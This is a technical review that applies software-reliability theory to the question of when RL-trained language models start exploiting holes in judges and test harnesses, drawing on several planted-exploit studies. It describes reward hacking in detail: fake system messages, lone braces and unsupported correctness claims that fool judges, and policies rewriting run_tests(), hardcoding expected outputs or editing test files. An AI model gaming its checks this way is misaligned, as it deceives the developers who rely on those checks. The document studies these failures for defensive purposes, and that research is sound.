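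Removing one fault that appears every five years is worth as much to a single user as removing a thousand of these rare ones. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a relatively small number of common faults, which turned up early in the software's life. Once a program had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, the typical user was better off waiting for most faults to cause trouble than installing every fix in advance.

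Waiting can be the better choice because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. That risk is worth taking for a common fault, but fixing one that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years prevents almost no failures. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence, also from Adams, that some large systems eventually stop improving because the next fix is as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable.

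Reliability also improves more and more slowly before that point. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failure record of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, suggest why some faults cause failures much more often than others. A program usually has to follow a particular series of branches to reach a given piece of code, so the chance of running that code is the product of the chances at each branch. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. They found that a log-normal distribution roughly matched how often different parts of a 10,000-line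 program written for the European Space Agency ran.

Bishop and Bloomfield also cite Mullen, who found that a log-normal distribution fitted Adams's data better than Adams's power law. Across seven IBM and Stratus products, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the failure rate was between 2.6 and 3.5. If it is 3, a fault one standard deviation above the median causes failures about 400 times as often as one the same distance below it. The argument from branching does not carry over directly to a language-model judge, which has no comparable tree of branches.

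### A limit that does not depend on the curve

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, avoid guessing the distribution of fault sizes by asking which distribution would be worst. If a fault causes failures at rate λ, and testers remove it at its first failure, it survives a test of length T with probability e^(−λT). A surviving fault adds λ to the program's failure rate, and a removed one adds nothing. Its expected contribution after the test is therefore

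λe^(−λT)

This is small for common faults, because testers have almost certainly removed them, and small for very rare faults, because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst faults lie in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and there the contribution is 1/(eT). The expected failure rate that N faults can leave behind is therefore at most

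N/(eT)

Suppose a judge has 20 holes. Its developers draw 76,800 samples from a fixed policy, as many as Lyu and colleagues used in a training run, and repair each hole the first time a sample exploits it. However likely a sample is to exploit each hole, the expected rate of exploits afterwards is at most 20/(2.718 × 76,800), or about 0.0001 per sample. Doubling the number of samples would halve this limit.

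Each fault's contribution is also the continuous version of p_i(1 − p_i)^n, that fault's term in the discovery probability. So N/(eT) is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new fault, even if nobody repairs anything. For the five-fault program in the earlier example, the bound after 1,000 inputs is about 1 in 540, and the actual chance is 1 in 2,100.

The formula uses only the length of the test from the failure record, but it also needs an estimate of N, which may be hard to get. The limit applies to the average failure rate across tests, so the rate after a particular test can be higher. For example, a single fault with λ = 1/T has a 37% chance of surviving the test, and if it does, the actual failure rate is 1/T, which is 2.7 times the limit.

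If the failure rates are log-normal, Bishop and Bloomfield can lower the limit to N/(√(2π)σT), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rates. For σ = 3, the new limit is about 2.8 times lower than the original, N/(eT). The improvement is modest because the original limit already scales correctly with N and T.

### Why training breaks the limit

The limit on the failure rate holds only if people keep using the program in the same way, so that each fault's rate stays constant. It also requires that no input triggers two faults, that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that testers find and correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield can relax the last requirement by changing the limit to Nd/(eT), where d is the average number of failures a fault causes before someone corrects it.

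Training against a judge breaks both the assumption about repair and the assumption about stable use. Normally nobody repairs the judge during a run, and the probability of hitting a hole rises after the first rewarded exploit instead of dropping to zero, as it would after a repair.

In the planted-hole experiment of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation set in after about 300 accepted exploits. If developers repaired every hole only at that point, the limit for 20 holes and 76,800 samples would rise from about 0.0001 to 0.029 exploits per sample, or about seven among the 256 rollouts in each step. Even this higher limit assumes the policy does not change before the repairs. If nobody repairs the holes, the formula gives no useful limit.

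Developers could meet the assumptions more closely by sampling from a policy without training it and patching the judge after every exploit, but the result would hold only for that policy. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) addresses the same problem in software, where a limit on the failure rate derived from one pattern of use may not hold for another. Bishop adjusts the limit according to how much more or less often each segment of the program runs under the new pattern, and can sometimes derive a limit that holds for any pattern. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of these segments, because it performs much the same calculations on every input.

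### What a test without failures can prove

A test that finds nothing wrong seems like the best possible evidence of reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little it proves. They suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester begins by treating all rates as equally likely. A failure-free test of length t0 makes high rates less plausible. When the tester averages over the rates that remain plausible, the chance of getting through a further time t without failure is

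t0/(t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. If 76,800 samples from a fixed policy contain no exploit, the chance that the next 76,800 contain none is also 50%, and the chance that the next million contain none is about 7%.

A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If testing were the only evidence, a system would have to run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing before we could give it even odds of lasting another billion.

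Littlewood and Strigini admit that the starting assumption that all rates are equally likely is unrealistic. A tester who starts out more confident gets a better result, but mostly because of that initial confidence. In their example, a tester sees 1,000 failure-free hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one version of the calculation, the tester has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46%. Non-Bayesian methods usually give results within a factor of ten of the Bayesian ones.

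Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 analysis shows that the prediction depends heavily on how many faults the tester assumes the program started with. If it started with one, and testers have looked for it for a time T, the chance of running for another T without failure is at least 75%. If it started with five, the guaranteed minimum is only 24%.

Repairs make it harder to predict future failures from past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could do unlimited damage, so testers cannot assume that a fix leaves the program at least as reliable as before. In their view, testers can be confident of that only after the repaired program has run for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

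Some regulators have accepted these limits. The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods of estimating them are not trustworthy enough. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs greater safety has to get it from separate, redundant protection.

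## How long does training take to exploit its first hole?

Reliability growth models can't predict when a policy will start exploiting a hole, because an exploit becomes more likely once the judge has rewarded it. Lyu and colleagues measured the timing directly in 46 training runs. Before each run, they also tried to predict which hole the policy would exploit first.

Their predictions rest on a quantity they call exposure:

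exposure = propensity × false-positive rate × rollouts per step

Propensity is how often the policy produces a given pattern before it trains against the judge, and the false-positive rate here applies only to outputs with that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. If a policy produces a pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a step of 256 rollouts contains about five examples, of which the judge rewards about 3.1. If the policy never produces the pattern, exposure is zero, no matter how often the judge would accept it.

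### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of answer already known to fool judges, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct and fake system messages. They measured the false-positive rates by submitting an example of each kind to seven judges as the answer to 471 problems.

The original policy produced so few of these patterns that, even if a judge had accepted all of them, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. To raise it, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy, rotating the doses so that every pattern had each dose once. This let them test the same judge on the same pattern at three propensities. They measured these propensities from 4,000 sampled answers,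 about 5% as many as one training run uses.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls that used a policy with no planted patterns. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 evaluation problems twice. Onset was the first evaluation at which a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen at least five percentage points since the start, if the next evaluation confirmed the rise.

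### Which hole came first

The policy exploited a hole in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it had neither.

The three control runs used the most vulnerable judge and led to no exploitation. In a separate check, an untouched policy trained against another judge with known holes and produced only five of the patterns in 76,800 rollouts.

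A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether training would exploit it. The checker that accepted a lone brace was 98% accurate, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93% accurate but was exploited in just one of three runs, because it accepted the most dangerous patterns much less often. Large judges could be vulnerable too, and one with 35 billion parameters accepted one of the patterns on 85% of problems.

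Exposure is most useful for identifying which pattern training exploits first. The false-positive rate alone distinguishes exploited patterns from unexploited ones nearly as well as exposure does. In the 24 core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time.

The 12 successes are also less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned six more policies, each with two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

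They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that, like a patch, rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

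All of this evidence comes from one small policy, 300-step runs and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find exploits outside the 14 patterns, and that planting patterns does not reproduce how exploits emerge naturally.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

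GRPO's way of computing advantages probably explains much of this. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted about two-thirds of the answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore moved the policy about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

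Rejected exploits matter too, because they push the policy the other way. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This value is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers on average. For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 60%, it is about +0.96 when q is 21% and −0.08 when q is 64%, so training on the hard problems makes the pattern more common and training on the easy ones makes it slightly rarer.

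The same formula explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and did not spread.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources. The judges' acceptance rates differed by a similar amount within a single source, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on problems from one source alone, so they can't rule out that the source contributed.

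### How many rewards it took

Patterns with higher exposure took over sooner. Across the 12 first onsets, the best fit was

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time. Lyu and colleagues suggest that onset requires a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits, and a policy that collects them twice as fast gets there in half the time. The actual number varied from 234 to 804. Policies collected them at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate implied by exposure, because the pattern became more common as training went on.

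In the example above, exposure was about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. If the average rate over the run is 1.5 times that, the policy reaches 500 rewarded exploits in about 109 steps. The fitted formula gives 89 steps, with a 90% range of roughly 50 to 165.

The formula was less accurate on the six runs with two planted patterns. Every onset fell inside its predicted range, but all six came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The formula is also of little use for patterns with an exposure below 1. It predicts their onset near or beyond the end of a 300-step run, so a pattern that never took over in these runs may only have needed more steps.

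### Waiting and growth

We can derive the time to exploitation by dividing it into two phases. The first lasts until the policy produces an exploit that the judge accepts. If exposure is x and well below 1, the chance of a rewarded exploit in any one step is about x, so the average wait is about 1/x steps. The same formula gives the average time for a fuzzer to find a rare crash. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) applies this reasoning to a policy's first correct answer to a hard problem, and the mathematics is the same for a first exploit.

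In the second phase, rewards make the exploit more common. Heckel and colleagues analyse an idealized policy that draws unlimited samples. Each update multiplies the probability of every output by an exponential of its advantage, then rescales them to sum to 1. With the simplest weighting, a rewarded output's advantage always exceeds an unrewarded one's by the same amount. If p is the probability of a rewarded output, each update therefore multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by a constant, which raises the log-odds by a fixed amount k.

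The log-odds start at −ln((1 − p)/p) and reach zero when the rewarded output makes up half of all outputs. If exploits are the only rewarded outputs, the total time to reach 50% is therefore about

1/x + ln((1 − p)/p) / k

An exploit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to appear for the first time, but its growth takes only about 2.3/k steps longer. Waiting for the first appearance should therefore take up most of the total time for very rare exploits and little of it for common ones.

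The waiting phase hardly mattered for the exploits that took hold in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. At an exposure of 3.1, the first step has a 95% chance of containing a rewarded exploit. Even at 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern the policy exploited in the main runs, the chance is 85%. The waiting phase therefore can't explain why onset in those runs scaled as one over exposure.

Growth may also be less steady than this model assumes, because judges reward correct answers as well as exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives how the log-odds of exploits against correct answers change when a judge accepts both. The change is the sum of two effects. The first is never negative and, all else equal, gets stronger as exploits make up more of the accepted outputs, so growth can accelerate. The second depends on whether the changes that make correct answers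 more likely than rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. If those changes favor correct answers strongly enough, exploits become less likely relative to correct answers while they are still rare.

### A test with planted words

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, provides data for testing the two-phase formula. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Stories with the word received the reward automatically, so the word's false-positive rate was effectively 100%. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

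The most common word, "whisper", was already in 84% of stories before training. The table shows how long the other five took to reach 50%. The last three columns give predictions for the other four words, calculated from the result for "forgotten". The first is based on log-odds rising steadily, and the other two on time being proportional to 1/√p and 1/p.

| Word | Stories with the word before training | Steps to 50% | Steady log-odds | 1/√p | 1/p |
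|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 25 | 55 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 45 | 183 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 55 | 277 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 77 | 537 |

The 1/p rule predicts far too long a time for every word. Assuming steady log-odds growth gives exactly the right time for "midnight", but little more than half the actual time for "ocean" and "copper", and less than a third for "Tuesday", which was in 47.7% of stories at step 100. Adding the wait for a first sample barely helps, because at 128 rollouts per step that wait should be only two or three steps for "copper" and about five for "Tuesday".

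The 1/√p rule comes closest overall, but it predicts discovery that is too slow for "midnight" and too fast for "Tuesday". Heckel and colleagues derive roughly this rule for GRPO's weighting when they measure time by the number of rollouts needed to find rare rewards.

Prime Intellect reports that the relationship flattens below 1%, but the figures don't clearly support that. "Ocean" and "copper" took almost the same time, but "Tuesday", which started at half the frequency of "copper", took more than twice as long as "copper" did.

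The starting frequencies may be too uncertain to answer the question. All six are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that they come from 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency from about 0.004% to 0.9%. A true frequency of 0.013% would mean about 60 steps of waiting and 40 of growth, close to what happened. But the other two words would also have to be much rarer than they seemed, and the sample is unlikely to have overstated all three.

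Besides rarity, the words differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest, which may partly explain why "Tuesday" was slow. "Copper" can appear as a copper key, for example, and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the story. Rewarding "Tuesday" led the model to write a different kind of story, which changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points.

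Other runs show that the timing can vary even for a single word. The policy earned a visible reward for following style instructions and a hidden one for using "silver". The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the visible reward required the policy to pass every check, which it almost never did. It took 47 or 51 steps when the visible task was so easy that the policy already earned full marks, and 58 or 77 when the policy could still improve at it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two rewards for influence over the policy.

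A difference in how exploits were rewarded can explain why the results for very easy tasks differ from those of Lyu and colleagues, who saw no exploitation on easy problems. In their mathematics runs, an exploit replaced the answer and could not receive a higher reward than a correct one. "Silver" added to the reward for a good response, so it increased the reward even when the visible score was perfect.

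Prime Intellect also told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors, without mentioning "silver". Use of the word began rising sharply at step 41 instead of 64, and a model with 3 billion parameters gave a similar result (step 53 instead of 66). Mentioning metals may have made the model more likely to write "silver" from the start. These appear to be single runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

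### Why the two studies suggest different laws

Lyu and colleagues found that the time to exploitation was inversely proportional to exposure, while the planted words took much less time than a 1/p rule predicts. The two results differ less than they seem to, partly because the studies define exploitation differently. Prime Intellect's threshold was 50% of outputs, while Lyu and colleagues used a rise of five percentage points, which takes a pattern that starts at 3% only to 8%. If log-odds grew steadily, raising exposure from 2 to 8 would cut the time to 50% by only about 30% but roughly halve the time to a five-point rise. If time were inversely proportional to exposure, it would fall to a quarter.

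Steady growth can also explain why onset took a roughly fixed number of rewards. A rise of five percentage points in 256 rollouts is 12.8 more exploits per step. If the number of rewarded exploits grows by a fraction k each step, the policy collects about 12.8/k rewards before the number has risen by that much, whatever it was at the start. That total is 500 when k ≈ 0.026. A pattern with an exposure of 3.1 would then reach onset after about 64 steps, collecting rewards at an average of 2.5 times its initial rate. Lyu and colleagues observed averages between 1.2 and 3.4 times, so their reward counts don't rule out steady growth.

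They did test a measure based on logarithmic growth, which also accounted for how much more often the judge accepted a pattern than the average answer. Its correlation with the onset step was 0.73, against −0.84 for exposure, which is negative because higher exposure went with earlier onset. Exposure had the stronger correlation, but the difference is too small to favor either measure with only 14 onsets.

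Prime Intellect also used a learning rate of 10^(−4), 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues. The rise from 7.81% to 50% in 11 steps implies a growth rate of about 0.22, nearly nine times the 0.026 estimated above. A higher learning rate moves the policy further with each reward, so fewer rewards are needed. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) likewise found in *SimHack* that onset depends on the learning rate and number of rollouts as well as the initial rate of exploitation.

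Theory gives a reason to expect 1/p in some cases. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses a policy that learns about each kind of output only from samples of that output. An output that is ten times rarer appears in a tenth as many samples, so its log-probability grows a tenth as fast. The time it needs to take over is therefore proportional to 1/p. In the model of Heckel and colleagues, by contrast, every rewarded output's probability grows at the same relative rate. A real language model is probably somewhere in between, because its outputs share parameters, which lets it learn about one output from samples of another.

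The difference is small for the exposures that Lyu and colleagues tested, but large for natural ones. For an exposure of 0.03, their formula predicts onset after about 11,000 steps, while steady growth at k = 0.026, plus the initial wait, gives about 280. Both figures rest on the generous assumptions that all the patterns the untouched policy produced were of one kind and that the judge always accepted it. The controls showed no exploitation in 300 steps, which fits the first prediction but is only weak evidence against the second.

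### Crowding out

A fuzzer keeps searching after it finds a crash, and some fuzzers concentrate on what they have tested least. AFLFast, which Böhme and colleagues built from AFL, shifts effort toward paths through a program that earlier inputs have rarely taken. It found at least ten times as many unique crashes as AFL.

Training does the reverse, because a successful exploit crowds out other outputs. Lochab and colleagues show that this happens even between outputs that earn the same reward. The more common output appears in more samples, so it receives larger updates and becomes more common still. Once another output's probability is far below one over the number of samples, it rarely appears, so rewards can't raise its probability again. The researchers confirmed each stage in a toy policy with three correct outputs, where nearly all the probability ended up on the one that was most common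 at the start.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found the same kind of concentration in small language models that had learned mathematics from several datasets, each with its own answer format. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers shifted the models to one format within the first pass through the training problems and suppressed the others. That format was not always the most common one at the start. In one model, 62% of answers initially used one format and 28% another, and training shifted the model to the second. In most runs, the models shifted to the format that had initially been most accurate.

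An exploit that the judge accepts more often can also overtake an established one. Six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues had a second onset, and in each case the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Three of the later patterns had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, but they had replaced the first by the end of the run. Early in training, an exploit competes with the policy's ordinary answers, most of which the judge rejects on hard problems. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the average reward rises to match that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can spread.

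To replace the first exploit, a later pattern must still be appearing in the rollouts. In one run, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the outputs, so the first exploit remained dominant. Each run reveals few holes, but the exploits that become dominant across many different runs can provide data about the remaining holes.

A KL penalty may preserve more of the alternatives. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold, the model still preferred one format but continued to produce some answers in another, with similar final accuracy. Lyu and colleagues trained without a penalty, so crowding out may have been stronger in their runs than in training that uses one.

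## Why are some holes exploited early, some late and some never?

Whether a hole counts as exploited early or late depends partly on how researchers define onset. Lyu and colleagues defined it as a rise of five percentage points. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, required exploits to make up at least 25% of outputs at two consecutive checks. Deng and colleagues used the first step at which exploits made up half of the rollouts.

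The choice of threshold can nearly double the measured onset time. Suppose an exploit starts at 0.1% of outputs, its log-odds rise steadily, and it reaches 50% after 100 steps. It would have reached 5% at about step 57 and 25% at about step 84. An exploit that levels off at 40% of outputs has no onset under the 50% rule. Onsets from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Six planted biases

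Wang and colleagues compared several holes under the same definition and similar conditions in CHERRL, their environment for planting known biases in a judge. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 to responses with one of four features: particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm or reassuring tone, or praise of the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a response follows instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

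They defined onset as the point when the average bonus across all outputs passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring outputs with the biased feature passes another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common onset along with the full range. They also calculated an odds ratio to measure how closely each feature was associated with good responses early in training.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
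|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the other two combinations, tone on instruction-following (VerInstruct) and format on medical questions (HealthBench). Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in ordinary responses to those tasks, and that the policy might have exploited them in a longer run. Tone was the first bias the policy exploited on medical questions, although the bonus was the same size on both tasks, so how soon a policy exploits a bias depends on the task as well as the judge.

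The odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones, using the first 60 steps. If 10% of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of successful ones did. Wang and colleagues argue that training reinforces a feature along with the good responses it appears in, so features with high odds ratios spread sooner. A feature that appears mostly in bad responses loses some of the benefit of its bonus.

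Six runs are weak evidence for this explanation. The biases appeared in the predicted order in both sets of tasks, but this would happen by chance one time in 36. The two sets are also not fully independent, since self-praise had the lowest odds ratio and the latest onset in both.

The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain why the policy never exploited two of the biases and the odds ratio to explain when it exploited the other six, but frequency could have affected all eight. A measure that combines frequency with the odds ratio would be a better test. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar measure for the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted, where the loss of accuracy tracked a word's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage over other outputs.

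Once exploitation began, it usually grew quickly. In five of the six runs, use of the biased feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of top-scoring outputs. This format may have been hard for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the original model for each feature directly, it succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the others.

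Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 had almost no effect on how fast exploitation grew after onset. GRPO may partly explain this because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards in a group differed only by the bonus, its size would cancel out.

### Repeated runs and a simulator

Each onset in the table comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same training can differ a lot. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy was trained against the same judge ten times with different random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A later run may therefore exploit a hole that an earlier one never did.

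Deng and colleagues measured this variation on a much larger scale. They recorded 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts, using two small Qwen3 models and 33 "recipes" (combinations of model, problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts). The models wrote code for programming problems, and the holes were in the test harness rather than in a language-model judge.

In most of the runs, the prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution but did not show its code. The policy could write its own version, and a solution that passed that version earned the same reward as one that passed the real tests.

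Deng and colleagues then built a simulator, SimHack, to predict onset without carrying out the full training run. It doesn't contain a language model. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that the policy's answer will be correct, an exploit or something else. It works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the untrained policy, usually 1,024 per problem, to estimate the three starting probabilities.
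2. Take the problems scheduled for the next training step and draw random outcomes from their probabilities, one for each rollout.
3. Calculate how much better or worse each outcome's reward is than the average for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those not sampled, because rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others.
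5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, and simulate the whole run 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

Deng and colleagues set the strength of the updates in step 4 by fitting the simulator to real runs. For the main test, they used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

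SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by an average of 11.3%, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes was 0.85. For comparison, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of the other five. Those predictions were off by an average of 23.5%, and the rank correlation was 0.67.

The 23.5% also measures how much onset varies by chance, since the two groups of runs used identical recipes. Even a perfect forecast of the typical onset would miss the median of five runs by roughly 17%. SimHack's error is therefore about as low as this test could show, and is probably that low partly by luck.

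The recipe with the lowest learning rate also makes both methods look better than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because exploitation never reached 50%. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such runs to the last step, which is easy to predict. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

This much variation makes small differences in the CHERRL table hard to interpret. The gap between steps 68 and 91 could easily be chance, but the sevenfold gap between 68 and 478 probably isn't.

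### Problem order and rollouts

The order of the training problems had a large effect on when exploitation began. Deng and colleagues tried four standard orders: random, easiest problems first, most exploit-prone first and most exploit-prone last. They also designed several orders to delay exploitation and used SimHack to choose four of them. In real training, exploitation began an average of 96.6% later with the chosen orders than with the standard ones. The policies were also slightly better at solving problems legitimately before exploitation began.

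Exploitation began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when the policy has already discovered exploits and few correct answers compete with them. This fits with what Lyu and colleagues found, which is that exploits spread on hard problems and not on easy ones.

Sampling more rollouts per problem also made onset earlier, as expected if exposure matters, since exposure is proportional to the number of rollouts per step. But the effect could disappear or even reverse if onset is measured in rollouts instead of steps. With 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16, each step uses four times as many rollouts, so onset would have to come in a quarter of the steps to require the same number of rollouts.

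### How much the initial rate explains

Deng and colleagues conclude that the initial rate of exploitation alone does not determine onset. In some of their comparisons, the policy that exploited the hole more often before training took longer to reach 50%. This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who found that exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred.

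The two results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same run, where the policy, problems and learning rate were the same for every pattern, while Deng and colleagues compared runs in which these differed.

Deng and colleagues' initial rate also differs from exposure, which counts only rewarded exploits. The initial rate also includes failed attempts to rig the tests and correct solutions that come with a rigged test function. Neither earns extra reward from the hole, so a policy could have a high initial rate but low exposure.

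A rare exploit can overtake a more common one, as happened in a smaller set of 20 runs. The prompts in these runs included example tests, and a solution earned full reward by passing the examples alone. At first, flawed but genuine attempts at the problem that happened to pass were fairly common. Answers that just returned the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

SimHack offers an explanation by estimating how strongly an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others. The sample answer for the top-ranked problem returned the right outputs for three specific inputs and zero for all others. A policy can use this trick on any problem that shows examples, but a flawed algorithm that happens to pass one problem's examples is unlikely to help with another.

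The initial rate still matters a great deal, since SimHack cannot make a forecast without the rate for each problem. The evidence supports using exposure to compare holes within one planned run, but the number of steps before onset also depends on the recipe and on chance.

### Models that can find exploits but rarely use them

Some policies hardly exploit holes, even when they are capable of it. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to produce exploitation through reinforcement learning. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and added clues disguised as specifications, logs or error messages to the problem descriptions. It mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

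The models learned to exploit the holes very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In an example run, the gap between the scores from the faulty and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstates deliberate exploitation, because the faulty checkers also passed some buggy programs that weren't attempts to exploit them.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen in fewer than 5%.

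This difference helps explain why capability tests can be poor predictors of when exploitation will begin. An exploit that a policy could write on request has no effect if the policy never writes it during training.

The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models and often saw exploits take over. The type of hole probably matters too. The prompt Deng and colleagues used named a test function without showing it, so a model might write its own version without intending to cheat, whereas many of EleutherAI's exploits required the model to find and use a disguised clue.

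### How contaminated data makes exploitation more likely

Developers can accidentally raise a policy's propensity to exploit before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a number puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can change either. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything.

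They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they kept only solutions that passed the test. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 190 (1.2%) passed by cheating. A hole in the test can therefore let exploits into the fine-tuning data and then cause them to be rewarded during reinforcement learning.

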